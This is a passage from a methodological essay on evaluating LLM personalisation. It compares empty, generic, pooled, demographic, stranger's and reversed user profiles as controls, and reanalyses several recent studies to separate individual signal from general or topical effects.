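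A default profile is the text a summariser writes when the history is blank. Because the summariser and its instructions stay the same, this text has the usual format, length and stock phrases of a profile, along with the summariser's assumptions about people. If Ana's own profile does better, the improvement must come from her history. But a summariser given a blank history may simply write that it has no information, and the control is then little different from an empty profile. Telling it to describe a likely user avoids this but changes the task. A default profile also won't reproduce guesses that the summariser bases on cues in Ana's history, such as calling her a busy professional because she asked about a spreadsheet formula.

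A summariser can also write a pooled profile from the choices of many other people, which bases the description of the typical user on data rather than on a model's assumptions. The pool must exclude Ana's own choices. The profile also has to be informative, and a summariser that reads thousands of conflicting choices may write only that users vary. A researcher could ask for several candidate profiles and keep the one that best predicts the choices of people outside the test.

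Default and pooled profiles are both generic, since everybody gets the same text. A demographic profile, which lists facts such as age, sex and education, is the same only for people who share those facts.

| Control | What the reader gets | What could explain a better score with the person's own profile |
|---|---|---|
| Empty profile | No description of anyone | Facts about the person, general knowledge in the profile, or the presence of a profile |
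| Default profile | A profile written from a blank history | Anything the summariser took from the person's history |
| Pooled profile | A profile written from other people's choices | Differences between the person and the typical user |
| Demographic profile | The person's age, sex, education and so on | Differences between the person and others in the same group |

### Splitting the gain

With a generic profile, a researcher can divide the gain from a person's own profile into a general part and an individual part:

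$$\text{own} - \text{empty} = (\text{generic} - \text{empty}) + (\text{own} - \text{generic})$$

In the running example, preferences have mean 0 and variance 1, and each user has four observations. Suppose the reader's default is 1, so that with an empty profile it predicts 1 for everyone. A pooled profile tells it that the typical user is at 0. Each user's own profile states the shrinkage estimate, and the reader adopts whatever value a profile gives. The expected squared errors are then:

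| Input | All users | User at the mean | User at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty profile | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Pooled profile | 1.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 |
| Own profile | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.50 |

Own profiles reduce the average error by 1.5, and two thirds of that reduction comes from correcting the reader's idea of the typical user. The user at 3 also gains 1.5 in total, but the pooled profile raises this user's error by 5 and the individual information lowers it by 6.5. The user at the mean does best with the pooled profile, which describes them exactly. An average gain can therefore look the same whether a profile helps by describing people in general or by describing the person. The split is more informative when researchers report it separately for typical and atypical people.

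The split also depends on which generic profile the researcher uses. Suppose the summariser's default is 0.5 instead of 0, and it gives that default half the weight. Own profiles have an average error of 0.56, which improves on the default profile by 0.69 but on the pooled profile by only 0.44. The other 0.25 comes from correcting the summariser's wrong estimate of the average. Each user's history helps correct that estimate, but so would giving the same sentence for every user.

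On any one task, the general and individual parts add up to the total gain, but averaging their shares across tasks can give a different result from adding up the points. Suppose the scores on one task are 50 with an empty profile, 70 with a generic one and 72 with the person's own, and on another task they are 60, 58 and 68. The general part is 91% of the gain on the first task and −25% on the second, which averages 33%. Adding up the points instead gives a general part of 18 out of 30, or 60%. Researchers also can't combine the general part from one experiment with the individual part from another, because a generic profile may add much less for a reader that already has a lot of information about the population.

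### Adding a generic profile to the history

Liu and colleagues found that a reader often predicts better from a written summary than from the raw history. To test whether the summariser's prior explains this, a researcher can add a condition in which the reader gets the raw history and a generic profile describing what people are usually like. If the reader lacked only general knowledge about people when it had the raw history alone, its score should rise to about the level it reaches with the person's own profile. If the score doesn't change, the summary probably helped by removing noise or by doing some of the reasoning.

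In the running example, a reader that uses the average of four observations without adjustment has an error of 1. A generic profile that puts the typical user at 0 would let the reader reduce that error to 0.5, but only if it gave the profile the right weight. A reader that ignored the profile or followed it too closely would not improve, even though the summary helped because of the prior. If the gain comes from the prior, typical people with short histories should benefit most, so this is worth checking.

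The added text may also do harm by making the prompt longer or distracting the model. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *Twin-2K-500*, using each person's own summary. They gave GPT-4.1-mini people's survey answers and had it predict how the same people answered 88 further questions, most of them from classic experiments on decision-making. Accuracy was 71.7% with the full record as plain text, 70.5% with the same record in a structured data format, and 68.0% with a concise summary. Adding the summary to the structured record lowered accuracy to 67.9%.

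So a summary with no new evidence about the person lowered the score by 2.6 points when the reader already had the record. A test with a generic profile should therefore also include a condition that adds neutral text of the same length. Otherwise, a drop caused by the extra text could hide a benefit from the prior.

The summary in this experiment was less accurate than the raw record, so it had no advantage that a prior could explain. It still scored nine points above random answers, which scored 59.2%, but the comparison didn't include an empty profile, and much of that margin may have needed no information about the person. Some of the twins' answers support this suspicion. In one problem, all the twins working from the full record chose the safer of two gambles, whereas people were much more divided. Only 4.0% of twins refused a hypothetical vaccine, against about 45% of people. When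 every twin gives the same answer, the differences between their records have had no effect, so their accuracy on that question doesn't come from information about the individual.

### Digital twins with and without personal data

The 19-study digital-twin project by Peng and colleagues included an empty profile. GPT-4.1 received each person's full survey record in the main condition, only 14 demographic facts in a second, and no personal information in a third, where the prompt was identical for everyone. The last comparison used random answers drawn evenly from the whole scale.

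Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between predicted and actual answers, with distance expressed as a fraction of the scale. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between predictions and answers across people, then averaged these correlations across questions.

| Input | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Empty profile | 0.734 | 0.080 |
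| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record improves on random answers by 0.119, and the empty profile alone improves on them by 0.105. The empty profile therefore supplies

$$\frac{0.734-0.629}{0.748-0.629} \approx 88\%$$

of the gain in accuracy. The 14 demographic facts add another 10%, and the rest of the record adds about 2%, which is too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.37).

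The 88% is too high as a measure of GPT-4.1's knowledge of people, because random answers are a weak baseline. If people's true answers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a random guess would be off by one third on average, for an accuracy of 0.667. Always answering 0.5 would be off by one quarter, for an accuracy of 0.75. A model can gain a good deal just by avoiding the ends of the scale, so some of the empty profile's 0.105 probably comes from moderate answers and not from a correct idea of how people respond.

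The personal data matters more when measured by correlation. Demographic facts nearly double the correlation, and the rest of the record raises it by another third. As in the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo, predictions can distinguish between people better without coming much closer to their exact answers. On a question about feeling a lack of control, which Peng and colleagues chose as an especially clear case, moving from demographics to the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

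### Why the empty profile's correlation isn't zero

A prompt that is the same for everyone contains nothing to distinguish one person from another, so predictions made from it should have a correlation of about zero with people's answers. The correlation was 0.080 because participants didn't always see the same questions. Some of the 164 outcomes combine answers to different versions of a question or from different experimental conditions.

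If half the participants rate a fee of $5 and the other half a fee of $50, those shown the larger fee object more, and the model's answers follow the same pattern. The model's answers then correlate with the human ones across all participants, even though the model has no information about any individual. The 0.080 reflects this dependence on the version of the question, which probably also contributes to the 0.145 and the 0.197. Calculating the correlation separately for each version would remove the effect. When Ahn and colleagues subtracted the item mean from the answers in this project, the empty profile explained only 0.10% of the remaining variance.

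Comparing against an empty profile is therefore useful even for a measure that supposedly captures only individual differences. Without that comparison, the whole 0.197 would have seemed to come from knowledge about individuals.

### How to read the small gain over demographics

Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins rely heavily on demographic stereotypes instead of using the rest of the record. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers based on the full record differed by an average of 0.132 from those based on demographics alone and by 0.252 from the human answers. But the same model gave both sets of answers, and the full record contains the same 14 demographic facts. The two sets would also be close if the other answers in the record had little to do with the new questions.

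Results from the same project's conventional prediction program suggest that this is part of the explanation. That program too was only marginally more accurate with the full record than with demographics alone, although it could learn from other participants' answers which parts of the record mattered. It matched the twins' accuracy after training on about 75 other people's answers, and their correlation after about 180.

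The project did not test a generic profile, so we can't tell how much of the 0.014 gain over the empty profile came from information about the individual and how much from information about people in general. A generic profile might have done quite well. Even with full records, the twins' average answers differed from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation, so a correct description of how Americans typically answer could have improved accuracy for many people.

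The same gap makes it unclear why the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The model may have made better use of these people's records, or its default may already have been closer to them. Subtracting each twin's accuracy with an empty profile from its accuracy with the full record would help distinguish these explanations.

### Training on everyone's answers as a control

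Training a model on many people's answers teaches it how people usually respond, so this training can play the same role as a pooled profile. In *Aplaud*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, on all respondents' answers to Pew surveys and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They then adjusted a small set of the model's internal numbers separately for each respondent, using 20 to 40 of that person's answers. The method stores what it learns about a person in the model rather than in a written profile.

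Averaged over the five survey datasets, accuracy was 55.2% after standard shared training and 60.7% after the best version of the individual adjustment, which suggests that the individual part of the gain is 5.5 points. But a different method of shared training, also without individual adjustment, reached 57.3%, which leaves 3.4 points. With Mistral-7B, another small model, switching to this second baseline reduces the difference from 5.0 points to 2.0. The apparent size of the individual part therefore depends on how well the control captures the general part. A poorly written pooled profile would exaggerate the individual part in the same way.

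Li and colleagues also gave GPT-5, without further training, a profile of each respondent. It averaged 51.5%, less than the small model after shared training. Adding the respondent's five most relevant past answers raised GPT-5's average to 59.7%, so specific answers helped far more than the profile result would have suggested.

The 51.5% alone doesn't show what the profile contributed. Removing the profile would show whether it improves accuracy, but not why. The profile may have described the respondent well, or any description of a plausible American may have been enough to make GPT-5 answer more like a survey respondent and less like an assistant. Only a comparison with a generic profile can separate these explanations.

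### Recommendations, ratings and popularity

A profile can improve predictions of what a person chooses while worsening predictions of how highly they rate it, or the reverse. *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models* (Wanyan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested written profiles on films, books and beauty products. A summariser wrote each profile from the earlier part of a person's history, and GPT-4o-mini then acted as that person. One task was to identify which three of ten items the person had chosen, and another was to predict the person's ratings.

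The table compares an empty profile with Wanyan and colleagues' method. That method drafts three profiles, merges them, and favours traits that, when altered, change the model's decisions. Picking three items at random would give an average share of 0.30. A lower rating error is better.

| Task | Input | Films | Books | Beauty products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chosen items found | Empty profile | 0.250 | 0.342 | 0.249 |
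| Share of chosen items found | Own profile | 0.396 | 0.627 | 0.471 |
| Rating error | Empty profile | 1.097 | 1.015 | 1.250 |
| Rating error | Own profile | 1.123 | 1.103 | 1.397 |

Profiles made the model much better at finding the chosen items but worse at predicting ratings. In all three product categories, its rating error was lower with an empty profile than with any type of written profile in the study. For books, Wanyan and colleagues found that the model without a profile rated almost everything between 3 and 5. Such cautious predictions are rarely far off. Profiles led the model to predict stronger likes and dislikes, often for the wrong items. For films and books, profiles made the overall distribution of ratings more realistic even though they increased the rating error, which is the trade-off from Cronbach's formula.

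A further test on films gives reason for caution about reading the gain in finding chosen items as individual signal. Wanyan and colleagues left the profile empty and gave the model only selected facts about each film. The model found 0.237 of the chosen films with genre alone and 0.490 with popularity alone. The popularity result is higher than the 0.396 with personal profiles in the main test, although the model may have had different information about the films there. Popularity records how many other people chose a film, so it is a kind of pooled control.

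Wanyan and colleagues then made popularity less useful by selecting alternatives that matched the chosen films in average popularity and rating. The share of chosen films found fell from 0.490 to 0.399 with popularity alone, and from 0.350 to 0.249 with average ratings alone. With ten films, popularity was still clearly the most useful fact. Wanyan and colleagues conclude that popularity lost its advantage, which is true of an easier version with six films, where the score fell from 0.740 to 0.540 and guessing gives 0.50. Matching averages doesn't make every pair of films equally popular, so popularity may still have helped identify the chosen films.

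The profiles may still have contained some individual information. In a separate test on beauty products, the researchers varied how popular the alternatives were, and their profiles generally kept higher scores than the raw history or profiles from older methods. They did not run this test for books, where the gain over an empty profile was largest. The film results do show that beating an empty profile is a low bar, since a single fact about what other people chose can beat it by more than the profiles did.

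### People and model judges disagree about personalised answers

The results so far measure prediction, but an assistant's users care about its answers. Zhang and colleagues tested whether people judge answers to be better when the model has personal information. Five models each answered requests twice, once without personal information and once with attributes taken from a real user's conversations. Three annotators compared the two answers without knowing which was which, on a scale from 1 (strongly preferring the unpersonalised answer) to 5 (strongly preferring the personalised one).

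Annotators rated the personalised answer the same as or worse than the unpersonalised one in 54.6% of cases. The average rating was slightly above the neutral value of 3 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and below it for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The models received only attributes that most annotators had already judged relevant to the request, which favoured personalisation. When models had to choose which attributes were relevant, they picked 40% to 60% of them, while each annotator picked about 20%.

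Language models acting as judges all rated the personalised answers higher than the annotators did, partly because several of them rewarded answers that mentioned the user's attributes, such as those that opened with a remark about the user's interest in machine learning. The annotators' ratings hardly differed between answers with and without such remarks. Models that made more of these remarks in their own answers also tended to reward them more as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across only five models.

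A model judge can therefore report a gain over an empty profile when the answer only looks more personal. An answer that begins "Since you like practical examples" looks personal whether the information came from Ana's history or from a generic profile that everyone gets. Comparing answers based on these two profiles would help to expose the problem. If the judge scores both equally highly, the gain comes from the appearance of personalisation.

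The human comparison also has limits. Its unpersonalised answers used no profile, so it doesn't show whether a generic profile would have done better or worse than either set of answers. The annotators were not the users whose attributes appeared in the prompts, and those users had not asked these questions. Someone who prefers short answers might value a shorter one more than an annotator imagining that preference would. The annotators agreed only modestly with one another (a rank correlation of 0.325), as expected when tastes differ.

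### Has anyone used a profile written from a blank history?

The empty profiles in the studies by Peng and colleagues and Wanyan and colleagues come closest to a default profile, but no summariser wrote them from a blank history. The reader just had no personal information. The results therefore measure how well the reader does with its own default, but not how much the summariser's assumptions would add.

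A researcher who already has a summariser and a reader could run this control with only a handful of default profiles, each tested on the same choices as the real ones. If the default profiles recovered most of the real profiles' gain over an empty profile, then the summariser's general assumptions, or the effect of having any profile, would explain most of that gain. If they recovered almost none, the gain would have to come from people's histories, though the researcher would still need a pooled profile to show how much of it is individual.

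### How different are people's preferences to begin with?

The individual part of a gain can only be large if people's preferences differ. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) gives some evidence that they do. The study covers 115 Chatbot Arena users who had each voted in at least 25 comparisons between language models. It ranks the models using each user's votes and compares that ranking with the one based on everyone's votes.

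The average rank correlation between personal and overall rankings depended heavily on the method. It was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which adjust each model's score a little after every vote, and 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the scores that best explain all of a user's votes together. Gârbacea and colleagues take both results as evidence that a single overall ranking misrepresents most users, and suggest that the Bradley–Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences.

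Noise is another possible explanation. The users asked 59 different questions on average, so each of 20 models appears only about six times per user if the votes are evenly spread. Bradley–Terry can give an extreme strength to a model that won its only two comparisons, whereas Elo ratings start at a common value and move away from it gradually, much like a shrinkage estimate. Both methods used the same votes, and the Elo result shows that those votes follow the overall ranking to some extent. The correlation of 0.04 may therefore reflect unstable estimates more than unusual tastes.

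Even the correlation of 0.43 understates how much users agree. If the overall ranking is nearly free of noise, the true correlation is the observed one divided by the square root of the personal ranking's reliability, which is the share of its variation that isn't noise. With a reliability of 0.5, the true correlation would be 0.61, and with a reliability of 0.25 it would be 0.86. Comparing rankings from two halves of each user's votes would give an estimate of reliability.

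Gârbacea and colleagues also described each user with 10 numbers for the topics of their questions and 768 for their writing style, without writing a profile. They report that these features together help predict which models a user will favour. The pooled control for such predictions gives every user the average rating of each model. The individual features have to beat that average on users left out of the training, since 778 numbers are more than enough to fit 115 people by chance.

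## What does giving the model another person's profile show?

A generic profile tends to be vaguer than Ana's own and rarely reads like a description of a real user, and a reader might respond to that difference alone. A wrong-person control avoids this problem by having the reader predict Ana's choices from the profile of another user, Ben, which the same summariser wrote from Ben's record. The two profiles have the same format, about the same length and a similar number of specific claims, and both make the prompt look personal.

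Both profiles also reflect the summariser's habits. If it describes nearly every user as liking clear structure and practical examples, that description appears in both, so any advantage Ana's profile has over Ben's must come from the sentences that differ.

Some of those sentences may still be guesses from cues in the record, such as "busy professional" in Ana's profile. If a guess is right, the control counts it as individual signal, even though it came from a stereotype. Swapping profiles only between people of the same age and occupation would remove many of these guesses from the comparison. The control also works with human judges. The Deezer listeners, for example, preferred their own music profiles to other people's.

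### A stranger's profile can do harm

Ana's profile can predict her preferences better than Ben's profile does because hers helps or because his misleads the reader. In the running example with four observations, Ana's own profile gives an expected squared error of 0.5, and a pooled profile gives 1. The estimate in Ben's profile is unrelated to Ana's preferences and has a variance of 0.5, so using it for her raises the error to 1.5.

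Own profiles therefore beat the pooled profile by 0.5 and strangers' profiles by 1. With the correct shrinkage weight $B$, the second lead is always twice the first:

$$\text{lead over pooled} = (1-B)\tau^2, \qquad \text{lead over a stranger's} = 2(1-B)\tau^2$$

Half of the gap between Ana's profile and Ben's is what her profile adds, and the other half is the damage his profile does.

Users of an assistant choose their own topics, so randomly swapping real histories usually changes the subject as well as the person. Ana asks about vaccines and train tickets, while Ben may ask about football and recipes. A reader given Ben's history may do worse on Ana's questions because his preferences differ from hers, or because his history has nothing to do with her questions. Surveys largely avoid this problem because everyone answers the same questions. For example, the topics stayed the same when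 Ahn and colleagues shuffled a model's predictions among participants of the same study.

### News articles with somebody else's history

Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, examined how much of a swap's effect comes from the change of topic. Their system assigned a news article to one of 15 categories, given the text of six articles from the same person's history. An encoder turned each of the six articles into a list of numbers, and a trained component compressed these lists into eight vectors. The language model Qwen2.5-3B received these vectors, rather than a written profile, along with the new article. They trained the system three times and tested it on 1,605 articles from 323 people. Always choosing the most common category would be right 47.6% of the time.

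The main tests kept each trained system fixed and changed only the history. One condition used a random person's history, which is the usual wrong-person control. Another used a similar person's history, with people paired so that their articles were as alike as possible overall. A third used a composite history, which replaced each of the person's articles with someone else's from the same category and, as a whole, resembled the person's own history in content. The composites drew on an average of 5.8 different people.

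Romanova and colleagues also measured accuracy without any history, both by hiding the history from the trained system during testing and by training a separate system that never received one.

| History | Accuracy (%) | Lead of own history (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Own | 79.4 | – |
| Composite, matched on content and category | 78.4 | 0.9 |
| None, in training or testing | 77.1 | 2.3 |
| Similar person's | 75.8 | 3.6 |
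| Hidden during testing only | 74.5 | 4.8 |
| Random person's | 69.2 | 10.1 |

Using a person's own history adds 4.8 points compared with hiding histories from a system trained with them, but 2.3 points compared with a system trained without them. The first system has learned to rely on histories, so hiding them puts it in an unfamiliar situation, while the second has learned to get more out of the new article itself. The 2.3-point figure is the better measure of the benefit, because an operator who decided against using histories would deploy the second system. It was also fairly stable, ranging from 2.1 to 2.6 points across the three training runs.

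The random swap makes histories look more than four times as valuable as they are. Accuracy was 10.1 points higher with a person's own history than with a random person's, but only 2.2 points higher than that of the system trained without histories. The other 7.9 points, about 78% of the gap, are harm done by the wrong history, compared with half in the running example. A reader that gives histories too much weight, or treats a change of topic as a clue, would lose more accuracy from a swap than the formula predicts.

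### How much of the damage comes from the topic

To isolate the effect of topic, Romanova and colleagues replaced the six articles with only their category names. Accuracy was 76.7% with the person's own categories and 68.0% with a random person's. This 8.7-point gap is 86% as large as the gap with full articles. Accuracy with the person's own categories was still slightly lower than that of a system trained without history, so the gap again comes mainly from the random person's misleading categories.

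The benefit of the full history also depended on its topics. Compared with hiding the person's own history, showing it raised accuracy by 9.7 points when the new article's category appeared among the six earlier articles, and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points when it didn't. Compared with a similar person's history, the person's own was 9.6 points better when only it contained the right category, but 4.6 points worse when only the similar person's did. The system seems to have used histories largely as a hint about which categories to expect.

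Replacing one or two of the six articles with a random person's lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, while replacing four lowered it by 4.5 and replacing all six by 10.1. One or two wrong sentences in a profile might similarly lower accuracy only slightly as long as the rest is accurate, though nobody tested this with written profiles.

### People the system had not met in training

All 323 people in the test also appeared in the training data, with earlier articles. People tend to stick to the same categories, so guessing each person's most frequent category in the training data is right 67.5% of the time, about 20 points better than guessing the most common category overall. A system could therefore learn to use a person's history only to identify them, and then recall what their articles are usually about.

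Romanova and colleagues split the people into two halves, trained systems on each half, and tested them on both. The table shows how many points higher the systems scored when given a person's own history rather than another person's. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Own history compared with | People seen in training | Unseen people |
|---|---|---|
| Random person's history | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
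| History hidden during testing | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Similar person's history | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
| Composite, matched on content and category | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |

For unseen people, swapping in a random person's history still lowers the score by 7.9 points, although using the person's own history is only 0.8 points better than hiding it. Almost all of the 7.9-point gap therefore comes from the harm done by the wrong history, so the random swap alone would make the system seem to use new people's histories well. The advantage of the person's own history over a similar person's falls to 0.65 points. The interval includes both zero and a benefit of 2.2 points, so it doesn't rule out a real advantage. Each system also trained on only half the people, which gave it fewer chances to learn how to use a history.

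Another experiment supports the idea that histories can work like names. Romanova and colleagues trained a system by always pairing each person with the history of one particular similar person. It reached 78.9% accuracy, almost as high as the system trained on people's own histories. When they gave it people's own histories instead, accuracy fell to 76.1%. The system may have learned to recognise each person by the borrowed history, or it may have adapted to what the borrowed histories contained.

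### A second task, and the same histories as plain text

A small test on film descriptions shows why it is useful to run a control with another person's history as well as one with the history hidden. The model had to choose the tag a user would give. On 692 requests from unseen people, accuracy was 45.1% with the history hidden, 50.0% with the person's own history, 50.1% with a similar person's and 49.6% with a random person's. The person's own history raised accuracy by 4.9 points over a hidden history but by only 0.4 over a random person's, so nearly all of the gain came from having a history, no matter whose. The test couldn't have detected a small individual effect, because it used one training run and the similar histories were almost identical to the originals by the encoder's measure.

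Compressing histories into vectors might have removed individual detail that a language model could use in text. To check this, Romanova and colleagues also gave the news histories to the language model as plain text, without any further training. Accuracy followed the same order as before, at 66.2% with the person's own history, 63.9% with a similar person's, 60.7% with none and 58.3% with a random person's. Although the model had no opportunity to learn who the people were through training, their own histories improved accuracy by 5.5 points over no history. A similar person's history improved it by 3.2 points.

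The check used raw articles, so it doesn't show what a written profile would do. A profile might reduce the topic problem, because a line like "prefers short answers" applies to any subject. It could also make the problem worse if the summariser mostly lists what the person has asked about.

### Relevant records from other people

An older experiment kept the topic close to the request and changed only whose record the model received. *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used six tasks from LaMP, the collection that also supplied the news and film tests. The researchers trained Flan-T5-base, a model with only 250 million parameters, to complete each task with one past record in the prompt. The record was either random or the most relevant to the request, and it came from the person making the request or from a pool of other people's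 records.

Relevant records from other people improved results on two tasks, choosing film tags and writing titles for scholarly papers, and worsened them on the other four. Relevant records from the same person improved results on almost all six. The film result agrees with the later finding that anybody's history helps with that task. Wu and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of record, unlike Romanova and colleagues in their main comparison, so other people's records can't have done worse because the model first met them at test time. But a record relevant to Ana's request can still come from someone whose tastes are nothing like hers.

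Wu and colleagues also mixed records, for instance by combining other people's articles with headlines the person had written. Results clearly improved when the responses were the person's own, but using the person's own inputs made little difference. This suggests that Ana's choice of short answers matters more than what she asked about. For film tags, however, a list of past responses also shows which tags the person uses most, so it could help in the same way as the category names in the news task.

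Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, made the swap stricter by matching individual records. A record consists of a context, such as a product review, and the user's action, such as the rating. For each record, they looked for three records from other people that were similar in context, relevance to the current request, length and, where dates were available, time. They did not match on the action, because the action would show the preference. A Qwen3.5-9B reader received the records as text, without a summary.

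The table shows how much each version of the history raised the log-probability of the correct answer per token (a word or part of a word), compared with an empty history. A rise of 0.041 makes each token about 4% more probable.

| Records given to the reader | Gain over an empty history |
|---|---|
| The person's own | 0.041 |
| Matched replacement from other people | 0.024 |
| Actions shuffled among contexts | 0.018 |
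| Random replacement from other people | 0.012 |
| Another person's whole history | 0.005 |

Matching reduced the drop from 0.029 to 0.017, so a difference in content explains about two fifths of the drop caused by a random replacement. A larger share of the drop remains after matching here than in the news task. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues used a program to select records from each history, and had trained it by rewarding it for choosing records that helped more than matched replacements did. The selected records were therefore more distinctive than an ordinary history would be.

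Records with shuffled actions did worse than a stranger's record in which each action was still paired with its context. A record can help by showing the model how to do the task, which requires actions that fit their contexts, no matter who took them. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the pairing mattered only for product ratings, but they had trained their models for the task.

The comparison also leaves out 12.5% of records, because Liu and colleagues could not find three acceptable matches for them. Unusual contexts are the hardest to match, so the results are probably least informative about people with unusual histories. They describe the results as effects of replacing text for one fixed reader, not as causal effects of who the user is.

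### Scrambled descriptions and model evaluators

Researchers can also test a model that judges answers by giving it another person's profile. For *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 requests from users of a Chinese AI assistant. They described each user with a card covering seven attributes, including age, region, education, device price, and how often the user liked or disliked answers. A fixed procedure assigned these attributes from activity logs and account data, so the cards are closer to demographic profiles than to summaries of preferences.

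Seven assistants answered each request with and without the card, and an evaluator trained on users' past preferences compared the two answers. The evaluator preferred the answer written without the card in 62.5% of comparisons when it didn't see the card itself, and in 54.8% when it did. Scrambling the card removed 57% of that shift. Hong and colleagues conclude that the shift comes from matching the profile to the user, not just from having profile text. But the other 43% remained even with the wrong card. Some of that may be chance agreement, because 65.6% of the users give little or no feedback, and a scrambled card will often be right about them.

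The part that disappeared could also have another explanation. The assistant wrote its answer from the true card, so the evaluator may have rewarded the answer for matching the card it was shown, whether or not the user would have liked it better. Scrambling the card also removes that match.

A separate test avoids this problem by checking the evaluator against choices made by real users. The evaluator's accuracy rose from 76.9% without a profile to 81.9% with the user's true profile. Adding text with no information changed accuracy by 0.1 points, so the mere presence of a profile made almost no difference. Reversing all seven attributes changed accuracy by 7.3 points. A reversed profile is a harsher control than a stranger's because it is wrong about everything. In the running example, reversing the estimate in Ana's profile gives an error of 2.5, which is 2 more than the error with her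 true profile. That gap is four times the gap between her true profile and a pooled one. A reversal can show that an evaluator responds to a profile's content, but it exaggerates how much the content helps.

### Does a small gap mean that nothing is individual?

Someone defending personal profiles could object that a similar person is an unfair comparison, because similar people share real preferences. If Ana's profile barely beats a similar user's, both may describe her well. In the running example, suppose the true preferences of the two users have a correlation of $r$. Using the other user's profile for Ana gives an expected error of

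$$1.5 - r$$

With $r = 0.5$, the other profile is as good as the pooled one. With $r = 0.8$, its error is 0.7, only 0.2 higher than the error with Ana's own profile. The error with Ana's own profile is still 0.5 lower than with the pooled one. A small gap between Ana's profile and the other person's can mean that her profile contains a lot of useful information that she shares with a group.

The objection is stronger for composites. Romanova and colleagues built each one by searching for articles that resembled the person's own in content and category, so it contains information from the person's history. The composite's 78.4% accuracy is 1.4 points above that of the system trained without histories, which suggests that some of this information was useful. A near-zero gap in accuracy between the composite and the person's own history therefore shows that the system used nothing from the history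 beyond content and category, not that the person's interests are the same as everyone else's.

Comparing a similar person's history with no history tests whether a group signal exists. The news results are mixed. With a similar person's history, the untrained model reading plain text did 3.2 points better than with none, but the trained system did 1.3 points worse than when it was trained and tested without any history. If the trained system had learned to recognise people by their histories, a similar person's history would have led it to predict that person's usual categories.

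An operator who only wants better answers can use a group signal and may not need individual profiles. Sorensen and colleagues found that, on some collections of ratings, eight shared profiles did about as well as a separate profile for each person. But a summary can be said to capture what is particular to Ana only if her profile does better than those of people like her. An atypical person may have no close match, in which case the most similar person's profile is little better than a stranger's.

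A more sensitive test would use only the requests on which Ana and the similar user chose differently. Suppose they agree on 80 of 100 requests, and the two profiles are equally accurate on those. If Ana's own profile is 10 points more accurate than the similar user's on the other 20, the overall gap is only 2 points, which is easy to miss. This test needs both people to have judged the same requests, as survey participants do.

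The average gap may also hide a few people whose own history matters a great deal. In the news test, a tenth of the people accounted for about half of the total effect of a random swap, but each person had only about five test articles. When Romanova and colleagues simulated data in which the effect was the same for everybody, chance alone concentrated the effect almost as much. Finding out whether atypical people lose more from a swap would take many more test questions per person.
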